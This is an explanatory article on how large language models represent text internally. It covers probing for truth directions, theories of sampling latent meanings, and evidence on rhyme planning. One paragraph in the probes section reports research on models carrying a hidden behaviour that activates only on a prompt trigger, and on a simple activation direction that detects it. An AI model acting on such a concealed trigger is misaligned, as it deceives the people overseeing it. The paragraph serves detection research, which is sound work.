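# Latent Representations in Large Language Models: Sampling Meanings, Decoding Text, and Whether Truth Is Encoded

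## How a language model turns text into vectors and back into text

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and nearly all such models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text and produces text, but in between it works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers call these vectors latent representations because they do not appear in the text itself. The space that contains them is called the model's latent space.

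People sometimes describe a language model as picking a point in a space of meanings and then putting it into words. Researchers have also asked whether a model's internal vectors encode whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is right. Both ideas are hard to judge without knowing what the vectors are, what determines them, and how the model turns them into words.

### From a prompt to a set of vectors

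Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model's software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a typical vocabulary this prompt comes to five tokens, one per word, while a long or rare word would take several. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

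P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The transformer computes these factors.

To do arithmetic on tokens, the model looks each one up in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, and its length varies between models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. In that model, the prompt becomes five of these vectors. At this stage, the vector for "is" contains no information about France.

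The layers then revise the vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running vector at each position the name "residual stream". Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update in two steps, here slightly simplified:

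h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and h₀ is the embedding. The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each layer only adds to the stream, so hₗ equals the embedding plus everything the first l layers have added. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B computes 160 of them for this prompt, counting only the vector that leaves each layer.

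The attention term in the update moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the tokens up to that point. It then applies a linear transformation to those tokens' vectors and adds their weighted sum to the stream at that position. The other term, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with much of a model's retrieval of facts. Roughly, in the example, attention heads carry information about "capital" and "France" to the position of "is", and MLPs help turn that combination into something that favours "Paris". The real computation is less tidy and spreads over many layers.

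Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. The activations at "France" are therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "was once". Only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to decide where to look for computations that need all of the input, and most experiments on truth take their vectors from the last position for the same reason.

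### From the last vector to a word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream at the first layer as holding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the stream at "is" holds a prediction of the next token, which can be extracted with a single multiplication by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one column of learned numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the multiplication gives each entry a score, called its logit. A token gets a high logit when the final vector points strongly along that token's column.

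Elhage and colleagues warn against taking the name "unembedding" to mean that this step undoes the embedding. They consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model does best when its output approximates how often each token follows the current one, so "Barack" leads to "Obama", whereas undoing the embedding would return "Barack".

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

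pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "located", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

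| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| a | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| located | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) A gap of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at temperature 1 and by about 7.4 at temperature 0.5, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As it approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. By convention, "temperature 0" means the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy selection.

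### Where chance enters

In a standard transformer, the text so far determines every activation, logit and probability, so the model computes the same vectors and probabilities each time it runs "The capital of France is". The only random step is when the software draws a token from those probabilities. If it draws "Paris", it appends the token to the text, and the model computes new vectors at the sixth position. The vectors at the first five positions stay the same, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. This repeats until the answer ends. Two runs of the same prompt have the same activations until they draw different tokens, after which the differing text makes their activations differ too.

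Real systems differ slightly from this account, because the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. Greedy selection should have produced the same answer every time, but the runs produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company traced the differences to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and a server changes that order depending on how many users' requests it is processing together. When two logits are nearly equal, a difference in the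 last digits can change which one is larger, and therefore which token is selected. After the company's engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains and affect accuracy. This variation comes from the hardware and the way the server schedules its work, whereas the only random step in the model's design is the choice of token.

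### Two things called "decoding"

The literature uses "decoding" for two different operations. The first is choosing the next token from the model's probabilities, either by sampling or by taking the most likely one, as in "greedy decoding". A better name for this is token selection. The second is extracting information from an internal vector. Ferrando and colleagues use the word in both senses. They call a step of text generation a "decoding step" and title their chapter on interpreting activations "Information Decoding". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses the second sense when it calls the standard kind of classifier trained on activations a "decoding probe".

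The clearer term for a mapping from an internal vector to words is a readout. The unembedding matrix followed by the softmax is the readout built into the model, and researchers have made others, including "lenses" that turn the vectors of intermediate layers into words. A readout involves no choice and need not affect what the model writes. Token selection does affect it, because the chosen token becomes part of the input. (The label "decoder-only", which many papers apply to models like Llama, refers to neither operation. The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder for translation, and most current language models keep only the decoder.)

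### Probes

Researchers often want to read a yes-or-no property of the text from a vector, so they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work and concludes that the residual stream contains much more information than the next-token predictions reveal, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence.

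The experiments of Poulis and colleagues show the procedure. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each one through the model and stored the residual stream at the final full stop. For each layer they then fitted a linear probe:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a vector of 4,096 weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call w a truth direction.

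A cheaper method skips the fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples and subtracts:

u = mean(h | positive) − mean(h | negative)

The score of a new activation is its dot product with u, the difference-of-means direction. This direction depends only on the two averages, whereas a fitted probe can pick up any pattern that helps separate the training examples, including accidental ones.

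Keeping probes this simple helps distinguish what the model has computed from what the probe computes itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves under mild assumptions that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The parameter settings that would give both prompts the same vector form a set of measure zero, and training from a random start has zero probability of reaching it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no such collision. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's vectors at all positions, working from left to right and trying vocabulary tokens at each position until the computed vector matches the stored one. So in principle the activations contain everything that anyone could work out from the text. A powerful enough classifier could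 reconstruct the sentence and judge it using its own knowledge, so its success would reveal little about the model. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so when it succeeds, the model has already put the property into an accessible form.

Even a linear probe can look accurate on its training data without having learned anything that generalises. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 of their statements. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, so they tested the probe on the 478 statements they had held out. A common variant is five-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. Ferrando and colleagues also describe control tasks, where a probe trained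 on randomised labels serves as a baseline.

The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 3, 2 and 0.5, and two false ones score 1 and −1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with a high AUROC may still need a new cut-off to classify statements correctly.

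Barez and colleagues describe a very crude direction that scored well. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models with a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. They built a difference-of-means direction from short exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. These exchanges were unrelated to the trigger, yet the direction distinguished triggered prompts from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

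To compare two probes, researchers often compute the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so even 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. A low value is harder to interpret. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on others, using a model with 8,192-dimensional activations. The activations varied appreciably along fewer than 100 dimensions, so two probes could differ greatly in the remaining thousands and still classify statements similarly. Plain cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred,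 while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions along which the test data vary accounted for 98%.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a vector, but the probe is not part of the model, and the model's later layers may never use the direction it found. For example, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in transformers that count objects in images, probes recovered the count accurately from some final-layer vectors even though replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's answer.

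## The claim that a model samples a meaning and then words it

Some researchers describe a language model as drawing a meaning from a learned space and then putting it into words, much as a human writer often decides what to say before finding the words. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, defends an informal version of this claim in *LLMs and Beyond* (2025). He argues that models compute with "wordless semantic vectors" that become tokens again only at the output layer. On this view, people who call a model a next-token predictor confuse what it was trained to do with what it learned. Human writers choose words to fit a planned sentence, and sentences to fit a paragraph, so a model predicts those words better if it models the thinking behind them.

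This is accurate for a single step of generation, but a model uses its output layer 100 times to produce a 100-token answer. Drexler also doesn't describe a step where a model draws a meaning at random. That part of the claim comes from Hui Jiang's mathematical theory in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2023).

Murray Shanahan gave a much sparser description in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Strictly speaking, a large language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. Shanahan argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge, since at bottom it only predicts how a sequence continues. Many readers took this to mean that models are nothing more than predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan keeps the definition but rejects that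 reading, and regrets having written that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction instead of "cast as" it.

Shanahan's definition covers a model's inputs and outputs and leaves open what happens in between, so it and Drexler's description can both be true of the same model. Hui Jiang's theory is harder to classify, because it starts from the distribution of text and ends with what looks like a description of a process.

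### Intentions and messages

Hui Jiang starts with how people produce text. A writer first picks an intention θ from a set of possible intentions, with probability q(θ). The writer then produces a message x that conveys it, with probability q(x | θ). Readers see the message but never the intention, so θ is a latent variable, an unobserved factor that the theory assumes to have produced the words. Adding up over all intentions gives the probability of the message itself, which statisticians call its marginal probability:

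q(x) = Σ_θ q(θ) q(x | θ)

The theory also assumes that messages are nearly unambiguous. A reader who knew all the probabilities could infer the intention θₓ behind a message x with confidence of at least 1 − ε(x), where ε(x) is the message's ambiguity. Programming languages have an ambiguity of zero because any given program, even one with bugs, carries out one definite computation, although many programs can do the same job. Natural language is more ambiguous, but Jiang argues that it would be useless for communication if ε were usually large.

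The last premise is that, with a large enough transformer and unlimited training text, the model's probability for every message equals q(x). Jiang derives this from two known results, that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences and that maximum-likelihood training converges to the true distribution. Jiang acknowledges that no real model meets the condition exactly, and that for small models the gap can be so large that the theory doesn't apply. Assistants also depart from the premise because their developers train them further to make some replies less likely than they would be in ordinary text.

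From these premises Jiang derives Proposition 2. Let p(y | x) be the model's probability of reply y to prompt x, and let q(y | x, θₓ) be the probability of that reply from a writer who knows the intention behind the prompt. Then

| p(y | x) − q(y | x, θₓ) | ≤ ε(x)

The bound holds because the model's prediction is a weighted average over intentions, and the true intention has a weight of at least 1 − ε(x). The other intentions have a combined weight of at most ε(x), and since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, they can't move the average by more than that. The same reasoning applies to any set of replies, such as all those that name Paris. A bound on a single long reply would mean little, because the probability of any such reply is already tiny.

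Jiang extends the argument to prompts that contain several worked examples of a task, but the general error bound is wrong. If every example comes from the same intention, Jiang multiplies their ambiguities, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose that 90% of writers write reports, the rest write fiction, and a certain message fits both equally well. Its ambiguity is 0.1 if the writer meant a report. A second such message adds no evidence, so the ambiguity is still 0.1, but Jiang's formula gives 0.01 because it counts the prior probability of the intention again with every message. Examples that favour one intention do reduce the uncertainty quickly. Proposition 2 does not depend on the general bound.

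Jiang tested the theory on artificial languages with six intentions and 18 letters. In the unambiguous language, each intention had three letters of its own, and adding noise produced more ambiguous versions. A three-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters learned these languages. Its predictions stayed close to those of a writer who knew the intention, though the gap grew slightly as the language became more ambiguous. Jiang compared output probabilities and did not examine the model's activations.

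### Choosing a source or choosing tokens

A small example shows what the theory implies about how a model writes. Suppose that the prompt "The capital of France is" comes from a factual report with probability 0.9 and from a work of fiction with probability 0.1. The next word is "Paris" with probability 0.95 in the report and 0.3 in the fiction. A perfect predictor that sees only the prompt gives "Paris" the probability

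0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

If the writer meant a report, the prompt's ambiguity is 0.1, and the prediction differs by 0.065 from 0.95, the value for a report, which is within Jiang's bound. If the writer meant fiction, the ambiguity is 0.9, and the bound barely constrains the prediction.

Once the text contains "Paris", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is a report as 0.855 / 0.885, or 0.966. Any other word would have made fiction more likely than not:

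| Text so far | Report | Fiction | Log-odds of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2.20 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.966 | 0.034 | 3.35 |
| The capital of France is (another word) | 0.391 | 0.609 | −0.44 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the report's probability to the fiction's. Each new word adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. "Paris" adds 1.15, the logarithm of 0.95 / 0.3.

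Now add one more token. Suppose that after "Paris" the report has a full stop with probability 0.8 and the fiction with probability 0.2. A writer who picks the source first, and then writes from that source alone, produces "Paris" and a full stop with probability

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.690

A language model never picks a source. It draws "Paris" from the mixture, updates the weights and draws the next token from the new mixture:

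0.885 × (0.966 × 0.8 + 0.034 × 0.2) = 0.690

The two results agree for texts of any length and any number of sources. At each step, a perfect predictor gives the next token a probability equal to that of the text so far with the token added, divided by that of the text so far. Multiplying these fractions cancels everything except the probability of the whole text, which is the same sum over sources that the other procedure gives. So no number of texts would be enough to tell which procedure produced them.

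Hui Jiang moves from the distribution to a process when discussing how models follow instructions. For an unambiguous language, the theory gives the probability of a reply as

p(y | x) = Σ_θ q(θ | θₓ) q(y | θ)

where θ is now the intention behind the reply. Jiang reads this as saying that the model first selects an intention and then words it. The formula doesn't support that reading, because a model that only ever chooses tokens satisfies it equally well. The claim that a model samples a meaning can therefore be right about which texts come out, and how often, without describing the mechanism.

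For a standard transformer, the literal version of the claim is wrong, because chance enters only with the choice of each token. If the model had settled on "report" before writing anything, it would give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 every time, and its texts would no longer match the mixture. In a model that does match the mixture, the random choice of tokens gradually settles which source the text resembles. A real assistant need not match it, and whether such models settle on content before writing it is a question for experiments on planning. (Some other systems do draw a vector at random and then turn it into text.)

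### Inferring the source

If the model in the example had kept the original weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for the second token, it would have given "Paris" followed by a full stop a probability of 0.655, which is too low. A model predicts well only if its computation reflects how each word changes the probabilities of the sources. Statisticians call the updated probabilities a posterior, and calculating them is Bayesian inference.

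In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues used this idea to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In their account, a model learns during training to infer the hidden concept behind a document, because the concept helps predict the document's later words. Given a prompt of examples, the model infers the concept they share. They proved that this works when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and produce a word at each one. Transformers trained on a small synthetic dataset of this kind learned from examples in the prompt and, like large models, were sensitive to their order. LSTMs, an older type of network, also learned from examples, which suggests that the effect comes more from the structure of the text than from the transformer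 architecture.

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits this work with starting the Bayesian line of research. It also describes a later analysis that needs weaker assumptions and bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of mixture components and τ is the context length. As the context grows, this bound falls much more slowly than Jiang's exponential one.

These results are about predictions. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, looked inside the models for a particular latent variable, the mix of topics in a document. Their argument starts from a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the words doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, then the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden θ and then drawn every word independently given θ. Predicting the next word then takes the form

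p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

which is the calculation from the Paris example with a continuous range of sources. Word order obviously matters in real text, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it matters little for topic.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to Wikipedia articles and trained linear probes to predict its output from language models' activations. With 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2-large identified the main topic 88.5% of the time. Guessing would give 5%, but a probe on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights reached 58.1%, so a probe can infer much of the topic just from which words appear. A control on synthetic documents gives better evidence that training matters. They trained five small transformers, each on documents from a different topic model, and tried to recover all five kinds of topic from each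 transformer. The probes did well only on the topics that the transformer had been trained on.

Truth is a harder case than topic because it depends heavily on word order. "Paris is in France" and "France is in Paris" contain the same words, but only the first is true. De Finetti's theorem assumes that word order is irrelevant, so it gives no reason to expect a model to represent truth. The general argument about hidden sources doesn't need that assumption, but it shows only that predictions must reflect the posterior, not that a linear probe could find the posterior in the activations.

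### Why a latent variable might become a direction

Yibo Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address that gap in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They treat concepts as hidden yes-or-no variables. The prompt "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of them, such as royalty, and leaves others, such as gender, to be settled by the next token, "king" or "queen". They assume that each combination of concepts has its own token, so all the concepts can be read off the next token.

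Part of the argument depends only on the logits. The difference between the logits of "king" and "queen" is the dot product of the final activation with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whether the sentence is about royalty or ordinary people. Then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with the activation from every such context. The two differences are therefore the same vector, a gender direction, within the space those activations span.

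Constant odds hold when the concepts are statistically independent, but most concepts in real text are not. Yibo Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. When a context rules a value out, the model has to push that value's probability towards zero, and gradient descent on this task tends to align all the differences for one concept. Their proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts that were not independent, the directions for a single concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more. In Llama-2-7B, they found what they call partial alignment: differences between French and Spanish sentences lined up better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, but much less closely than in the simulations.

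A more direct link between activations and posteriors comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. In their model, hidden concepts c produce both the context x and the next token y, and the context affects the next token only through the concepts. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activation f(x) that feeds the unembedding satisfies

f(x) ≈ A [log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

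The bracket contains the log-posterior of every possible combination of concept values. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. If the formula holds and A preserves enough information about a yes-or-no concept, some weighted sum of the activation gives that concept's log-odds. Applying the function σ to the log-odds gives the concept's probability. A linear probe has the same form, so the theorem would explain why linear probes work.

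The conditions do a lot of the work:

- The model predicts the next token perfectly, and its vocabulary contains enough tokens with sufficiently different unembedding vectors.
- The context and next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The remaining doubt, ε, must approach zero.
- Knowing only the next token changes the probabilities of the concepts very little, by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
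- Given the context, swapping one of the relevant next tokens for another also hardly changes the log-posteriors.

Unlike the requirement of diverse tokens, the requirement of little doubt is not mild. Liu and colleagues checked it by training probes for 27 concepts and using their outputs as a rough stand-in for the posterior. Even at the most favourable 5% mark, ε was about 0.75, far from zero. They still conclude that the error is small, because ε enters through the product of |log ε| and the change that a token makes, and that product was at most 0.09. But |log ε| was small only because ε was large. With ε = 0.01, where the theorem is meant to apply, the same changes would give a product of up to 1.35. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy, not an estimate of the true ε. It is a poor proxy, since it spreads a total probability of one over 27 concepts that do not exclude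 each other, so the high ε is weak evidence against the assumption, but the check provides no support for it.

Their other tests on language models checked a consequence of the theorem. For each concept, they compared the difference between the activations of paired words, such as "accept" and "accepts", with the direction of a trained linear probe. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, the two directions matched for the same concept and differed for different concepts. The match held when they used separate word pairs for the two directions, and it disappeared when they shuffled the labels. This is good evidence that the concepts have consistent directions, but it doesn't show that the activations contain log-posteriors, because any other cause of linear directions would produce the same match. Also, most of the 27 concepts were word forms or translations, such as "album"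 and "albums" or "April" and "avril".

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tries to undo the mixing and recover each concept separately. Its theorem makes a stronger assumption, that the context alone nearly determines every concept. The log-posterior of a combination of concepts then splits into a sum with one term per concept, so 20 yes-or-no concepts need 40 numbers instead of more than a million. This assumption fits badly with the "king" and "queen" example, where the context leaves gender open. It also fails in the Paris example, where the prompt leaves 0.47 of a possible one bit of uncertainty about the source.

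Even with this simplification, a model may have more concepts than dimensions, so many different sets of concepts could explain the same activations. *Concept Component Analysis* deals with this by assuming that only a few concepts are active at a time. It trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an activation into a code and rebuild it, and compares the code with the estimates of supervised linear probes. The best version reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80. Sparse autoencoders, which have a similar design but are not based on the theory of posteriors, reached about 0.60 to 0.70. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. The theory seems useful for designing such tools, even though its assumptions are at best roughly true.

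### What this would mean for truth

Together, these results predict that if the truth of a statement is one of the hidden factors that shape text, a model that predicts text well should represent it, and a linear probe should be able to recover it. Liu and colleagues build the matrix A in their formula from differences between the probability of a combination of concepts given one next token and its probability given another, so a concept that is equally likely whatever the next token contributes nothing to the activation. Truth would therefore have to make a difference to the next token, and a general connection between truth and text would not be enough. The theorem also covers only the activation just before the unembedding, whereas researchers often probe earlier layers.

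Liu and colleagues did include truth in a later check with eight new concepts, using word pairs such as "authentic" and "fake". The directions for these concepts behaved much like the others. But this check tested the meanings of individual words, and a model could have a clear direction for "fake" without encoding whether "The city of Paris is in France" is true.

A further difficulty is that the latent variable in Hui Jiang's theory stands for what the writer means, which may be false. Suppose a student sincerely writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia". A model could infer the student's meaning perfectly without learning that the capital is Canberra. The distinction between report and fiction doesn't capture truth either, since reports contain mistakes and novels contain many true sentences. In this theory, facts can affect text only through q(θ), the probabilities of different intentions,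 because people may set out to say true things more often than false ones. How strong that influence is, and whether it makes representing truth useful to a model, are separate questions.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that language models imitate the human picture of the world and not the world itself. If they are right, a probe may recover what people generally believe, which would differ from the truth wherever many writers share a mistake.

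## Whether ordinary models settle on a meaning before writing it

A language model could write a rhyming line by improvising or by planning. If it improvises, it chooses each word to fit the words so far and finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end. If it plans, its activations represent the rhyming word early on, and this representation influences the words leading up to it. Both processes may produce the same line, so researchers distinguish them by changing the model's activations partway through and checking which later words change.

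Even a model that plans doesn't draw a meaning at random, since the prompt determines any plan that exists before the first new word.

### A rhyme represented before the line begins

The best-known evidence for planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

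To see how the model arrived at its second line, the researchers trained another network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound. At the newline after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

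Changing these features changed the lines the model wrote. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote lines ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too. The "rabbit" features had been promoting other features that favour comparisons, and "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". In a separate test on 25 random poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected, a line about moonlight that had ended in "night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

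This is strong evidence that the model can write towards a word. How often it does so is less clear, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their second network may have lacked the right features, or the model may not always plan. Two candidates were also active at once, so the newline seems to hold a shortlist, and the words the software samples along the way can still favour one candidate over the other.

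### Smaller models plan less

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a model might continue "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If removing a representation of Austin at "Texas" stopped the model from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

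They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task needs only a single word of foresight. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". The models differed mainly on cases that need "an", since "a" is the more common choice:

| Parameters | Choice of "an" where needed | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
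| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always chose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Improved with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | More than 80% correct | Many active in both |

Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found similar features in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left". They cite these in reply to the objection that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have nothing to plan, an explanation that is much less plausible for the dog sentences. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters often computed the number of dogs correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

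Couplets require the model to look further ahead, and the results for them were weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused attention heads to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it met the condition for forward planning. However, the words it wrote before the rhyme did not set up the new rhyme any better than the original words had. There were some exceptions over short distances. For example, a feature for "night" could become active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

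Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, concluded that it had improvised. They count a feature as part of a plan if it passes two tests. First, multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix must rank a future word among the top tokens. Second, suppressing the feature early must remove that word from the output and also change the next token and at least one word in between. A feature that matters only just before the word appears counts as improvisation. No feature passed both tests in the couplet. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to favour "habit" only at the last step. A well-fitting rhyme is therefore poor evidence that a model planned it.

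On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from 0, so the code needs a "1" near the end to refer to that element. Nainani and colleagues found a feature for "1" that was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was predicting a comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

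Another of their cases looks doubtful. They trace a plan for the "2" in the formula for tetrahedral numbers back to the model's lowest layer, at the word "find" in the task description. Such descriptions usually say "find the nth tetrahedral number". If this one did, the model had not yet processed "tetrahedral" at that point, so the activation could not have contained a plan for the formula. Suppressing a feature can change later text even if the feature is not a plan.

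### Predicting a word is not the same as planning it

In *What's the plan?*, by contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe planning as universal after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they took the difference between the average activations at the end of first lines with each sound, then added it at a single position in new couplets. Adding the direction for "-ight" changed Gemma-2-9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

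To check whether the earlier words had set up the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then asked the model to finish the rest. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, and they did so about as often for lines written under the intervention as for ordinary lines. In a question-answering task, adding a direction for a different answer also changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

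These results conflict less with those of Hanna and Ameisen than the conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their search rule found, and they acknowledge that it misses many. Maar and colleagues shifted the whole activation, which is a stronger intervention. But beating chance at the last word is fairly easy, because a model could do it by preparing only a few words before the end. Both sets of results are consistent with models that prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead and rarely shape the whole line around it.

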